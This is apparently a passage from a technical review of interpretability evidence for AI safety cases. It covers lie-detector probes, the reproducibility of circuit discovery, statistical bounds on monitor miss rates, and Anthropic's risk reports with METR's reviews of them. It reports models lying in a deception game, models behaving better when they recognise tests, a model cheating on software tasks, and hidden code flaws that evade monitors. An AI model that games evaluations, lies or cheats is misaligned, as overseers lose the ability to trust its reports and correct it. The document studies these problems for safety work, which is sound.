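| A request resembles an old tutorial, and the model writes sound code | F off | F off | F on |
| A request has a modern style, and the model hides a flaw | F on | F on | F off |

Developers often label a feature by having a language model read the passages on which the feature fires and write a short description. In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested such labels with a hidden-role game in which lying helps a player win. All 38 models tested lied at least once. In a Gemma model, features labelled "deception and betrayal" and "deception and manipulation" mostly stayed inactive during the lies, though one for secrecy in interactions fired reliably. In Llama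 3.3 70B, turning deception-related features down or up did not stop the lying, although the same technique could suppress talk of bananas. The researchers ran between 2 and 30 trials per model and call the results preliminary.

*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test of eight probes that earlier researchers built to detect truth, lies or deception. Three models answered factual questions both as an ordinary assistant and in the role of someone with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther. The study scored each probe by AUROC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen true answer above a randomly chosen false one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

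Most probes did well when each answer followed the instruction that had produced it. But a probe could succeed just by detecting the role-play instruction, so Von Klinski and colleagues put the true and false answers after the same role-play instruction. One probe, which reads the model's activity as it answers "Did you lie?", fell from 0.901 to 0.328 in Llama 3.3 70B. Another fell only from 0.906 to 0.901.

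That second probe failed a different test, which checks whether probes confuse truth with obedience to instructions. The researchers asked the model for the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets, then supplied either "(13)", which is correct but breaks the instruction, or "[11]", which is wrong but follows it. The probe scored 0.032, meaning it almost always ranked the wrong answer as more truthful. All but one of the older probes scored below chance, and the exception scored 0.000 on another test. The label "truth" had fitted the probes because the true answers in their training data usually also followed instructions.

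Von Klinski and colleagues then trained a probe on examples that included instructions to give wrong answers. It passed all three of their tests for confusions of this kind and scored 0.976 on the role-play answers. But they had designed its training data with those confusions in mind, and there are probably others. In Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe passed the three tests almost perfectly but scored only 0.171 on the role-play answers. Some of the role-play failures are also open to dispute, because the researchers count a statement as a lie if it contradicts what the model says as an ordinary assistant. A reader who thinks that a model playing a flat-earther isn't lying may see nothing wrong with a probe that doesn't flag its statements, but the obedience test doesn't depend on that definition.

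Testing on varied topics does not guarantee coverage either. *Rift* (2026) reports that, in a small Qwen model, a probe trained on lies about geography perfectly separated lies from honest answers about science and history. But all the lies came from the same prompt template, so the probe may have learned to recognise the template. A stricter test would use a different format of deception from the one the probe was trained on.

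A developer could respond by training one probe on many kinds of deception or by building a separate probe for each. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) supports the broad approach. Probes trained on a single kind of truth or lie scored above 0.95 on that kind, but one of them dropped to about 0.28 elsewhere. A probe trained on all the kinds did well on every one. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) found that a universal probe improved detection by only 0.032 on the same scale, compared with 0.108 from matching probes to types of deception. They obtained the larger figure by choosing the best probe for each type after seeing the results, so it is closer to an upper limit than a prediction. Both approaches require examples of every kind of deception that the safety case covers.

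### Scoring explanations by what they predict

If an explanation of a behaviour is right, it should help someone predict what the model will do when the prompt changes. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, built a system at Anthropic called CHIVE that tests explanations in this way. It has four steps:

1. Run a model on tens of thousands of prompts, most of them from real conversations, with 30 responses to each.
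2. Have a second model look for unexpected behaviour in the responses.
3. Have an AI agent edit the prompt in 5 to 15 ways and measure how each edit changes the rate of the behaviour.
4. Have an independent AI judge assess how well the experiments support the agent's explanation.

In one case, Gemma 3 27B gave the range of randomNum(10, 2) as 2 to 9 in 26 of 30 responses, when the correct range is 2 to 11. After the agent renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in 1 of 30. We would expect this drop if the original names had caused the mistake.

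Karvonen and colleagues score predictions about particular edits rather than treating the written explanations as ground truth, because many of the explanations are probably incomplete or partly wrong. The claim that an edit changes the behaviour counts as true if the behaviour's rate moved by at least 50 percentage points and false if it moved by 15 or less. They leave out claims with results in between, which keeps borderline cases from making the score less clear.

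They used these claims to test three interpretability tools. One was a sparse autoencoder. The other two, an activation oracle and a natural-language autoencoder, are models trained to describe another model's internal activity in words. An AI predictor read the conversation and estimated the chance that each claim was true, with or without one of the tools. None of the tools improved its predictions, and this held for two target models and for predictors from three companies. The tools' descriptions usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but rarely connected them. In the natural-language autoencoder's descriptions, a judge found an explicit statement of cause for only 0.6% of the claims in which the edit had changed the behaviour.

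This result does not count against ablation or patching, because Karvonen and colleagues allowed the predictor only to read the model's activity. Letting the predictor intervene would have come close to running the experiment it was supposed to predict. Most of the behaviours were also fairly simple. In a post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that the tools might do better on more sophisticated behaviour, such as writing code to fool a grader. They still conclude that causal claims based on the tools' output should count only as "suggestive evidence". They also point out that a statement about a model's internal state often implies a prediction. For example, the claim that a model thought a forbidden shortcut was legitimate is reassuring only if the model would not have taken the shortcut had it thought otherwise.

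The company could score its account of F in the same way. Suppose it says that F responds to the style of old tutorials. Before running any tests, its analysts would write down which edits should remove the flaws, such as modernising the wording, and which should not, such as changing the customer's name. Other analysts, who have seen only the conversations, would make their own predictions. If the two groups do equally well, knowing about F has not helped the first group predict the model's behaviour on new requests.

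### How many clean cases are enough?

Suppose the company tests its monitor on n flawed programs and the monitor catches them all. If the true miss rate is p and the cases are independent, the chance of this result is

(1 − p)ⁿ

The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance of occurring. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

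p ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three behind several of the bounds given earlier.

| Cases with no misses | 95% upper bound on the miss rate |
|---|---|
| 80 | 3.7% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001%, or one in a million |

A single miss raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so one miss in 3,000 cases would give 0.16%.

Only flawed programs count as cases in a test of a monitor, because a monitor cannot miss a flaw in a sound program. If 8% of requests produce hidden flaws, as in the earlier experiment, the company needs 37,500 requests to collect 3,000 flawed programs and 37.5 million to collect three million. In a test of removal, every request to the altered model counts, but if reviewers recognise only half of the flaws, the bound on the true flaw rate doubles. At 10 million requests a day, even a bound of 0.1% allows for 10,000 flawed programs daily.

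The bound also assumes that the test cases are a random sample of what the model will meet. Suppose the altered model writes 3,000 sound programs, but 5% of customers' requests are of a kind the test left out. In the worst case the model fails on all of those, and the overall bound is

0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 100% ≈ 5.1%

Running a thousand times as many tests of the familiar kind would only lower this to 5%. Deliberate attackers pose a greater problem because they do not choose inputs at random. A weakness that affects one ordinary request in a million can affect every request from someone who has found it.

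### When the count is misleading

**Cases that are not independent.** The company might get its 3,000 programs by running 100 prompts 30 times each. If the outcome depends entirely on the prompt, it has 100 independent cases and the bound is 3%, not 0.1%. For partial dependence, survey statisticians use the formula

effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where m is the number of cases per group and ρ is the correlation within a group. With m = 30 and ρ = 0.5, the 3,000 programs are worth about 194 independent ones, and the bound is roughly 1.5%. A clean result gives no way to estimate ρ, because every case has the same outcome. The company would have to estimate it from the unmodified model or assume the worst. Prompts made by changing the names in one template have the same problem, even if no two of them are identical.

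Choosing a feature on the same data used to test it can make its miss rate look too low. Joshi and colleagues note that searches through many explanations can turn up patterns by chance. Suppose an autoencoder has 4,000 features, and each fires on 90% of flawed programs because it responds to code in general. The chance that a given feature fires on all 80 flawed programs is 0.9⁸⁰, or about 0.02%. If the features are independent, there is about a 58% chance that at least one of the 4,000 does. An analyst who picked that feature would calculate an upper bound of 3.7% on its miss rate, although the true rate is 10%.

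A bound that holds for all 4,000 features at once is about 11.3/n, or 14% for 80 programs. Fresh data are a better solution, because a feature chosen by luck would almost certainly miss some of the next 80 flawed programs. The company's 2,000 test requests were fresh because it had used none of them to find F. They would no longer be fresh if the company adjusted F after each failure and retested it on the same requests.

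**Model organisms that differ from natural misbehaviour.** Since serious sabotage is rare, a developer may have to collect examples of it from models trained to misbehave. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested how much the training method matters. They used seven methods to give small models one of three harmless quirks, such as mentioning submarines whenever a conversation turned to military matters. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often, then tried to discover the quirks with interpretability tools.

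How easily investigators could identify a model's quirk depended on the training method, the training data and the original model. With activation oracles, an investigator identified the quirk 41.1% of the time in models trained by the seven methods, but 16.3% of the time in models that had learned the same quirks by imitating another model's outputs. No training method consistently produced the easiest or hardest models to investigate, though one that mixed the quirk into a normal stage of training often led to low scores. Szablewski and colleagues worked with models of about 1 billion parameters and did not test whether ablating a component removes a quirk. Even so, a tool's success on one kind of model organism is weak evidence that it would succeed on another.

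Karvonen and colleagues suggest that planted behaviour may be easier to detect than natural behaviour because narrow training often leaves traces of concepts that appear nowhere in the prompt, so an investigator can look for anything out of place. In the natural behaviours they studied, the cause was usually an ordinary part of the prompt. The number of cases is also easy to overstate. A developer that runs 1,000 prompts on each of three model organisms, as many as in Anthropic's 2024 sketch, has 3,000 cases for questions about those three models, but only three for the question of whether the monitor works on a new misaligned model.

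### New versions of the model

A localization result applies to a particular model as well as to particular inputs, so a new checkpoint is also a gap in coverage. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, probes transferred between sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and other kinds of untruth much better in base models, which have not yet been trained as assistants, than in the chat models made from them. A monitor validated before that training could therefore lose part of its coverage afterwards, even if nobody changed it. Results may also not carry over from one model family to another. The "Did you lie?" probe scored almost perfectly on the obedience test in Gemma 4 but scored 0.141 in Llama.

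*Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025) suggests that training pressure can also make internal measurements less informative.

After each update, the company can run the old and new checkpoints on the same requests and compare F's activity and the number of flaws. If F fires less often and the flaws decline with it, the old account may still hold, but if F stops firing while the flaws continue, the monitor has failed. Similar results on a few hundred requests would be some evidence that F still works as before, but not enough to apply the old checkpoint's 0.1% bound to the new one. That would require another 3,000 clean cases from the new checkpoint. Changing the system prompt, adding tools or allowing longer inputs can also create conditions that the original tests did not cover, even though the weights stay the same.

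Customers who fine-tune the model create versions that the company will never see. The company can estimate how often its monitor fails in these versions by fine-tuning the model on data like its customers', but each fine-tuned model counts as only one case, however many prompts it answers. If the monitor still works in all 30 models fine-tuned this way, the 95% upper bound on the share of customers' models in which it fails is about 10%, assuming the 30 are a fair sample of what customers will do.

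## Would a second analyst find the same component?

To find feature F, the company's analysts had to choose a layer to study, an autoencoder to train, a replacement value for ablation and a scoring method. A second team working on the same model could make different but defensible choices and name a different component. If that happens often, the claim that F causes the flaws depends partly on who did the analysis.

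### 7,561 analyses of one task

*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) measures how much such choices matter when analysts look for the "Mary and John" circuit in GPT-2 small. Mahale wanted to know whether developers could use circuits in the technical documents that EU law requires for high-risk AI, so the study compares both the circuits analysts would find and the statements they would file.

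An analyst has to choose a method for scoring connections, an ablation method, the corrupted prompts, a performance metric, a threshold, the prompt wording and the sample of prompts. Mahale took two to seven options for each choice from published software and planned to run every valid combination. One of the seven scoring methods crashed every time, which left 15,840 combinations. Before the main run, Mahale had fixed the analysis plan and drafted an abstract for either outcome.

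No circuit met the threshold in 8,279 of the combinations, so only 7,561 produced a claim. Almost every combination produced one if it used comprehensiveness, which measures the damage from removing a circuit, but 78% failed if they used sufficiency, which measures what the circuit can do alone. Comprehensiveness therefore accounted for 52% of the claims instead of the planned 25%.

A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short statement of where in the model it mainly lies (early, middle or late layers) and how large it is (sparse, moderate or distributed). Mahale didn't use a language model for this step because its wording might have varied for reasons unrelated to the circuits. The most common statement was "early layers, distributed", at 41.1% of the results, followed by "late layers, sparse", at 28.5%. Regardless of size, the circuit was mainly in early layers in 47.9% of the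 analyses and mainly in late layers in 43.6%, although all of them examined the same behaviour in the same model.

The circuits themselves had little in common. Researchers usually measure overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. The median pair in Mahale's study had an index of 4%.

### The flip rate and the filability rule

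Mahale's main measure is the flip rate, the chance that two analyses picked at random lead to different statements. If N is the number of analyses and n_c is the number that lead to statement c, then

flip rate = 1 − Σ n_c(n_c − 1) / (N(N − 1))

where the sum runs over all the statements. Suppose ten analysts study a model, and six say "early", three say "late" and one says "middle". There are 10 × 9 = 90 ways to pick a first and then a second analyst. In 6 × 5 + 3 × 2 + 1 × 0 = 36 of them the two agree, so the flip rate is 1 − 36/90, or 60%.

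The flip rate in Mahale's study was 73.2%. It would have been about 89% if nine statements had been equally common and 0% if all the results had agreed, so the results were closer to an even spread than to agreement.

Mahale also proposes a rule for deciding whether a claim is "filable", meaning stable enough to submit to a regulator. The analyst lists all the defensible choices, runs the combinations and finds π\*, the share that support the commonest statement. The claim is filable at tolerance α if

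π\* ≥ 1 − α

At a tolerance of 20%, at least eight of the ten analysts would have to agree, so the "early" claim fails because only six did. Mahale's 41.1% is far below the 80%, 90% and 95% needed at the three tolerances set in advance. Mahale also wrote a version of the statement for members of the public affected by a system's decisions. At its simplest, this version had only two possible forms, and the more common one reached 72.9%, still below the 80% needed at the loosest tolerance.

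With this rule, a regulator does not have to decide which analytic choices are correct. But the rule is more lenient than it may seem. If eight analysts say "early" and two say "late", the claim passes at a tolerance of 20%, although two analysts picked at random would disagree 36% of the time. The result also depends on the list of choices, because every combination counts equally. A company could raise the share of combinations that support its preferred statement by listing several near-identical variants of whichever method produces it. Mahale asks for a published source for each option, which makes this harder but does not prevent it.

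### What would make analysts agree?

One remedy is to require all analysts to use the same method. Mahale calculated what the flip rate would be if analysts agreed on any one of the seven choices but could still differ on the other six.

| Choice | Options planned | Flip rate if everyone chose the same option |
|---|---|---|
| Performance measure | 4 | 59.4% |
| Ablation method | 7 | 70.1% |
| Method of scoring connections | 7 | 70.2% |
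| Threshold | 3 | 70.7% |
| Corrupted prompts | 4 | 70.9% |
| Wording of prompts | 2 | 72.3% |
| Sample of prompts | 5 | 73.1% |

Standardising the performance measure reduces disagreement between analysts the most, probably because different measures test different claims. Comprehensiveness tests whether a circuit is necessary, but a necessary circuit may not be sufficient. Specifying which property is being claimed in a safety case therefore removes some of the disagreement.

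Circuit size matters even more. Of the 7,561 circuits Mahale's procedure selected, 2,492 had 10 connections and 2,067 had 10,000, so many of the disagreements were between an analyst who had kept almost nothing and one who had kept nearly a third of the model. When Mahale dropped size from the statement and compared only circuits of equal size, the flip rate fell to 27.1%.

That average includes the circuits with 5,000 or 10,000 connections, which all led to the same statement. For circuits with 2,000 connections or fewer, Mahale's figures for each size imply that two circuits of equal size lead to different statements about 45% of the time. A developer who wants to say that a small part of the model causes a behaviour would be relying on these smaller circuits.

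The discovered circuits carry some information. Their flip rate was 27.5%, compared with 42.3% for random circuits of the same size under the same form of statement. Without matching for size, the random circuits looked more consistent than the discovered ones, but this was an artefact. A random circuit with 1,000 or more connections touches all 156 of the model's attention heads and MLP blocks, so it always produces the same statement.

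Mahale studied one small model and one task, and says the results don't show what would happen in a larger model. The threshold also let through some weak circuits. The smallest got only about 51% of the examples right, which is no better than guessing if the choice is between the two names. Few careful analysts would put such a circuit in a safety case. Mahale has registered a plan to repeat the study on Pythia-160M, a small model of a different design, with 924 runs of the search. No results had appeared by early December 2026.

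### Different ablations ask different questions

Analysts who ablate in different ways may disagree because they are testing different things. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* found that no two of seven well-known studies had used the same procedure. It also retested the "Mary and John" circuit, which the original researchers had found to be 87% faithful. Reasonable changes, such as ablating connections instead of whole components or using activity from another prompt instead of an average, could push the score above 100% or below 0%.

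The circuit's score even depends on whether the analyst averages across prompts before or after dividing the circuit's result by the full model's. Suppose the full model scores the right name higher by 4 on one prompt and 0.1 on another, and the circuit does so by 3 and 0.3. Averaging first gives 3.3/4.1, or 80%. Dividing first gives 75% and 300%, which average to 188%. The original study averaged first, and dividing first gave substantially higher scores.

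Two analysts can find different circuits in the same model without either being wrong, as the compiled transformer that computes the fraction of tokens that are "x" shows. One of its connections carries each token's position, which the model needs but which is the same for every prompt. Replacing the connection's activity with its value on another prompt changes nothing, so an analyst who uses this method leaves the connection out of the circuit. An analyst who sets the activity to zero has to include the connection, because this destroys the position information. All three automated methods in the study found the correct circuit perfectly when it was defined using the same kind of ablation as the search.

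The company's claim about F also depends on the value used to replace it. Its analysts replaced F with its average over ordinary coding requests, which tests whether the flaws depend on F rising above its usual level. A team that set F to zero would test whether the flaws depend on F at all.

### Noise in the estimates

Analysts who follow the same procedure can still get different circuits from different samples of prompts. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat a circuit as an estimate, like the result of an opinion poll. A connection's effect varies from prompt to prompt, so analysts average it over a sample and keep the connections with the highest averages. If many connections have similar averages, a small change in the sample can alter which ones analysts keep.

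In GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of a connection's exact effect across prompts was typically about half the mean. Measuring exact effects is slow because each connection needs separate runs, so most researchers approximate them with gradients. With one common approximation, the standard deviation was often larger than the mean.

Méloux and colleagues then measured how much this affects the circuits. They created 100 new datasets by drawing prompts at random from the original, allowing repeats, and searched for a circuit in each. Across three models and three tasks, the average Jaccard index was 0.561. Two circuits of equal size with that index share about 72% of their connections. The researchers suggest calling a circuit stable only if the average is above 0.8, but describe this threshold as tentative.

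Changing the search settings had a larger effect. Two searches for the "greater-than" circuit in a 1-billion-parameter Llama model differed in how they averaged scores and what they used for ablation. The resulting circuits had 28 and 10 connections, and the reported overlap implies that they shared only 3. Yet the two circuits disagreed with the full model about equally often, on 19% and 20% of prompts, so an analyst would have no reason to prefer either one based on performance.

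Better methods can remove some of the noise. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, identify a flaw in one popular approximation. It averages the gradient over a series of steps from the corrupted prompt to the clean one, then multiplies that average by the total change in activity. Suppose there are two steps. In the first, the gradient is 1 and a connection's activity stays at 0. In the second, the gradient is 0 and the activity rises to 4. The rise had no effect on the output, but the approximation gives a score of 4 × 0.5 = 2. Multiplying each step's gradient by the change in that step and adding the results gives the correct score of 0. When the researchers drew new samples, circuits found with this correction were at least as stable as those found with the original method, and often more stable.

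The new method did not produce consistent circuits across different wordings. In GPT-2 small, Wu, Tonin and Cevher found two groups of sentence templates for subject-verb agreement whose circuits shared almost no connections. They conclude that the model uses different circuits for different templates, so the disagreement reflects incomplete coverage of templates rather than noise.

### More than one right answer

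Collecting more data reduces noise, but it cannot distinguish between explanations that fit equally well. Statisticians call this non-identifiability. In the A-or-B case, two analysts can name different components without either making a mistake.

The same evidence can also support more than one account of what a component does. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work that listed every valid explanation of small networks trained on Boolean functions, which are simple rules with true-or-false inputs. In that work, several circuits reproduced a network's behaviour without error, a single circuit had several valid interpretations, and several algorithms matched the same network. The number of explanations grew rapidly with network size.

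One response is to require only that an explanation predict or control behaviour, not that it be unique. That may be enough for a diagnosis, but finding one explanation that fits does not support the claim that F is the only cause. Méloux and colleagues add that unstable circuits do not prove non-identifiability, since ordinary noise can also produce them.

### Different circuits, same mechanism?

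Makou and colleagues give the best reason for thinking that disagreement between circuits may not matter much. They studied five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, on a copying task in which the model has to continue a sequence such as "A B C D … A B C" with "D". They used five sets of prompts, four ranging from rare to common words and one mixed, and searched three times per set in each model, which produced 75 circuits. Their search method, ACDC, removes a connection if doing so barely changes the output.

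The circuits looked different. In the largest model, the average Jaccard index was 0.37 for circuits from different frequency bands. But it was only 0.39 for circuits from the same band, so most of the difference came from repeating the search. Three further results suggested that the model was copying in the same way throughout:

- Connections that appeared in only one condition improved performance in the other conditions by 81% to 97% as much as in their own.
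- In every model except the smallest, the connections shared by most conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.
- Swapping internal activity between frequency bands showed that the model's representations were interchangeable.

The researchers also checked that their tests could detect a real difference. They trained small transformers to copy from the prompt when given one cue and to answer from memory when given another, and the tests distinguished the two mechanisms.

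If Mahale's circuits were similarly interchangeable, a high flip rate would mean only that analysts had described one mechanism in different ways. Mahale replies that the circuits do not get the same prompts right. Any two were both right or both wrong on about 60% of prompts, but some matches can occur by chance. For instance, two circuits that are each right on 80% of prompts would match on 68% of them even if their successes were unrelated (0.8² + 0.2²). Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance, was 0.015 in Mahale's study, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

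This shows that the circuits fail on different prompts, but not necessarily that they work differently. Each circuit ran with the rest of the model ablated, and different ablations could cause different failures in the same mechanism. Makou and colleagues kept the method fixed and changed the words, while Mahale changed the method, including the ablation and the performance measure. Swapping activity between Mahale's circuits, as Makou and colleagues did with theirs, would be a more direct test of whether they work differently.

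The company's claim is about F in particular. Suppose a second team, which has not heard of F, studies the same flawed programs and identifies a component G. The company could ablate each component on the programs the other team used, then ablate both together. If ablating either one stops the same flaws, F and G may be two steps in the same pathway, or two descriptions of almost the same direction. If each ablation stops different flaws, both teams have found part of the cause. If only ablating F stops the flaws on new requests, G was probably a mistake.

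Measuring agreement precisely with human teams is too expensive. If five independent teams all name F, the 95% lower bound on the share of such teams that would name it is only 55%. Raising that bound to 80% takes 14 unanimous teams, and 95% takes 59. An automated grid like Mahale's can explore the choices at lower cost. One team can also repeat its own search and keep what most runs select, which Makou and colleagues found raised their circuits' accuracy by about 5 percentage points.

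### Testing methods on known answers

Analysts whose tools share a blind spot will all miss the same component, so their agreement does not show that a result is correct. To measure accuracy, researchers need models for which they already know the right answer, but *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) points out that there is no established way to obtain a provably correct circuit for a real language model.

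Researchers build models that contain a known circuit. For the InterpBench benchmark, they write a short program in a language whose operations match those of a transformer, and compile it into a transformer's weights. They then train a new transformer to carry out the same computation through the same circuit, but with weights closer to those of an ordinary model.

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), the main comparison of localization methods, included a model with a planted circuit for the "Mary and John" task. It scored each method by the probability that the method ranks a connection in the circuit above one outside it. The best method scored 0.81, and random ranking scored 0.44. Measuring the exact effect of ablating each connection scored 0.28, well below random ranking.

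On ordinary GPT-2 small, the exact method did best at finding circuits that behave like the full model. So a method can do very well at reproducing behaviour in one model and badly at finding the true circuit in another. Mueller and colleagues had to run the exact method on fewer examples because it is slow. They also point out that it tests connections one at a time, and the results may not predict the effect of ablating several together.

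Consistency doesn't guarantee correctness either. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) tested three methods on 16 InterpBench models, which contain planted circuits. In 11 of the models, each method made the same number of errors in all three trials. Overall, 72% to 81% of the errors were true connections the methods had missed, and two of the methods missed an average of 1.65 and 1.90 per model. Missed connections are the more dangerous kind of error for a removal claim, because the developer would leave them in place.

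Faithfulness is not always a reliable way to choose between candidate circuits. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compared pairs of equally large circuits that ACDC had found in InterpBench models. When ablation replaced activity with activity from other inputs, the worse circuit scored higher on faithfulness in 8.4% of cases. With zero ablation, it scored higher in 51.9% of cases, which is close to chance.

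For ordinary models, where nobody knows the true circuit, Mueller and colleagues use two scores. The first is higher when a circuit performs the task well, even if it outperforms the full model, while the second falls with any difference from the full model. The two scores can rank methods in opposite orders. *Slaying the Hydra* (October 2026) compared two recent methods on twelve combinations of model and task. On the second score, one method's circuits totalled 9.1 and the other's 1.0, out of 12 for a perfect match. The method that totalled 1.0 did better on the first score, mostly because its circuits outperformed the full model. A company that wants to explain why its model writes flawed code needs the second kind of score, because a circuit that writes more flaws than the model doesn't accurately explain the model's behaviour.

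Combining methods seems to help. In a competition based on the same benchmark, some of the most effective entries combined several methods or filtered out components whose effects were unstable (*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, 2025).

The benchmark's other half is closer to the company's claim about F, because it tests whether a direction or feature stands for a particular concept. In one task the concept is the carried 1 in two-digit addition. Adding 17 and 25 requires a carry, but adding 30 and 47 does not. If researchers have found where the model represents the carry, copying the activity there from the second sum into the first should make the model answer 32 instead of 42. In Llama 3.1 8B, the best method produced the predicted answer 65% of the time at its best layer, compared with 58% for ordinary neurons and 55% for sparse autoencoder features. Across the tasks, Mueller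 and colleagues found that autoencoder features were no better than neurons.

The company could test its analysts in a similar way by training several copies of its coding model, each with hidden flaws produced by a different chosen component, and having teams search for that component without knowing which it is. If a team finds it in 9 of 10 copies, reviewers have some measure of how far to trust that team's methods when it names F. That success rate may overstate how well the methods work on natural flaws, because the company would have built every copy to have a single cause and natural flaws may have several.

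## How have developers used this evidence so far?

Between September 2025 and November 2026, Anthropic published system cards and risk reports that used evidence from inside its Claude models to assess their safety. A system card describes the tests a developer ran before releasing a model. In a risk report, the developer argues from those tests and its safeguards that the remaining risk is acceptable. Much of the internal evidence concerns evaluation awareness, and Anthropic has mostly used it to check or corroborate its behavioural tests.

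### Steering Claude Sonnet 4.5

The earliest of these cases is in the September 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model showed signs of recognising tests, so its good behaviour in them might not have carried over to ordinary use. Anthropic's researchers found internal representations associated with being tested, suppressed them by steering, and ran tests again. The model then misbehaved more often in some of the tests.

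This is a localization result because changing an identified part of the model's activity changed its behaviour. It suggests that some of the model's good behaviour depended on recognising the test, and that the ordinary scores made the model look better than it was. But the steered scores don't show how often the model would misbehave in real use, because steering can leave some awareness of the test in place or impair the model's judgement.

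### The pilot report of October 2025

A month later, Anthropic completed its pilot sabotage risk report, which mainly concerned an older model, Claude Opus 4. In it, Anthropic (2025) said it had not used mechanistic interpretability "in any significant way". The argument relied on three claims: that Opus 4 was unreliable at very complex tasks, that it could not reliably hide its reasoning while doing them, and that it was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted across interactions. The evidence for the third claim came from more than a dozen kinds of behavioural test, hundreds of hours of human testing, and monitoring of the model in use.

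In the pilot report, Anthropic assessed evaluation awareness from the model's text. It found clear signs of awareness in about 5% of an automated auditor's conversations with Opus 4, and saw no significant change in behaviour in them. This method can't detect awareness that the model doesn't put into words. Anthropic expected internal tools to give firmer assurance in future, as it became harder to rule out that models were deliberately undermining their evaluations. It also said that the report did not straightforwardly apply to Sonnet 4.5 or Haiku 4.5, partly because both were more aware of being tested.

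METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, reviewed the argument and agreed that the risk was very low. But METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) lists evaluation awareness as a significant issue. Reinforcement learning might teach a model to recognise a test without any written reasoning. If so, a low count of written mentions would be weak evidence that the model was unaware of being tested. METR also thought that Anthropic had overstated the evidence from its model organisms. Auditors had caught flaws that were broad, common and easy to trigger, which is little evidence that they would catch subtle or rare ones.

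### Interpretability in the Opus 4.6 report

The next risk report, Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6, published in February 2026, included internal evidence as a formal part of its argument. It argued that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was "very low but not negligible". The third of its four main claims was that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's assessment. The report supported that claim with seven kinds of evidence, two of which drew on the model's internal activity.

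The first was steering, which Anthropic used to address evaluation awareness, the challenge it called the biggest for its alignment assessments (the tests and investigations it uses to look for harmful goals and behaviour). It used steering vectors from several sources to suppress features that might lead the model to believe it was being tested, and ran most of its "load-bearing evaluations" both with and without this steering. The section of the report describing this comparison gives no figures for how much the results differed, so readers can't tell from it how well the steering worked or how much behaviour changed.

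The second was a set of "exploratory interpretability investigations". Researchers spent several person-weeks on open-ended searches, partly by hand and partly with semi-automated tools. Anthropic thought it likely, though not certain, that the searches would have caught coherent misaligned goals that were active in many contexts. It did not think they were likely to catch misalignment that appeared only in contexts the researchers had not studied.

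Anthropic did not quantify these chances of detection, but suppose "likely" means a 75% chance of finding broad misaligned goals if they exist. By the formula given earlier, a search that found nothing would lower the probability of such goals from 10% to about 2.7%. If the search had only a 10% chance of finding misalignment confined to unstudied contexts, the same result would lower a 10% prior probability of that misalignment to about 9.1%.

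One of the tools was the natural-language autoencoder (NLA), which *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes in detail. An NLA consists of two language models that both start as copies of the model under study. The first turns a vector of internal activity into a written description, and the second tries to reconstruct the vector from the description alone. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, so the description has to carry information about the vector. It does not explicitly reward descriptions for being faithful or even understandable.

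During the audit of Opus 4.6, NLAs suggested that the model sometimes represented its situation as a test without mentioning this in its output. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their case studies with other methods, including changes to the prompts. They also had AI agents investigate a deliberately misaligned model, and the agents did better with NLAs than with the alternatives. An NLA description can suggest that a model represents a situation as a test, but it doesn't show whether this representation affects the model's behavior.

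Anthropic wrote that it did not understand its models' internal states well enough to reach a definitive conclusion from them. It compared the situation to neuroscience, which can't yet rule out deception in humans. It therefore relied on several kinds of evidence together, including the model's limited abilities, its training and its similarity to earlier models.

### METR's verdict on Opus 4.6

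METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* agrees with the overall conclusion but finds parts of the argument less convincing. It gives the following verdicts on the four main claims.

| Anthropic's claim | Rigour of the analysis | METR's view |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Models trained in the current way are relatively unlikely to have dangerous, coherent misaligned goals | Significant issues | Mostly agree |
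| 2. The alignment assessment found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6 | Sufficient | Agree |
| 3. Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the assessment | Significant issues | Uncertain |
| 4. Limits on hidden reasoning and long-term planning make ambitious harm very difficult under existing safeguards | Significant issues | Agree |

The second claim can be true even if the assessment was weak, because a poor search also finds nothing. The third claim is what makes the second reassuring, and METR was uncertain about it for three main reasons:

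1. Opus 4.6 had misbehaved in ways that suggested other, similarly severe problems might have gone unnoticed. On one set of long software tasks, for example, METR found that it cheated in more than 10% of runs, probably at more than twice the rate of its predecessor.
2. The evidence in the section did not add up to strong support for the claim.
3. Models can probably recognise artificial scenarios, including honeypots, which are situations designed to tempt a model into misbehaving. Without knowing how often this happens and how it affects behaviour, METR did not consider the results very informative.

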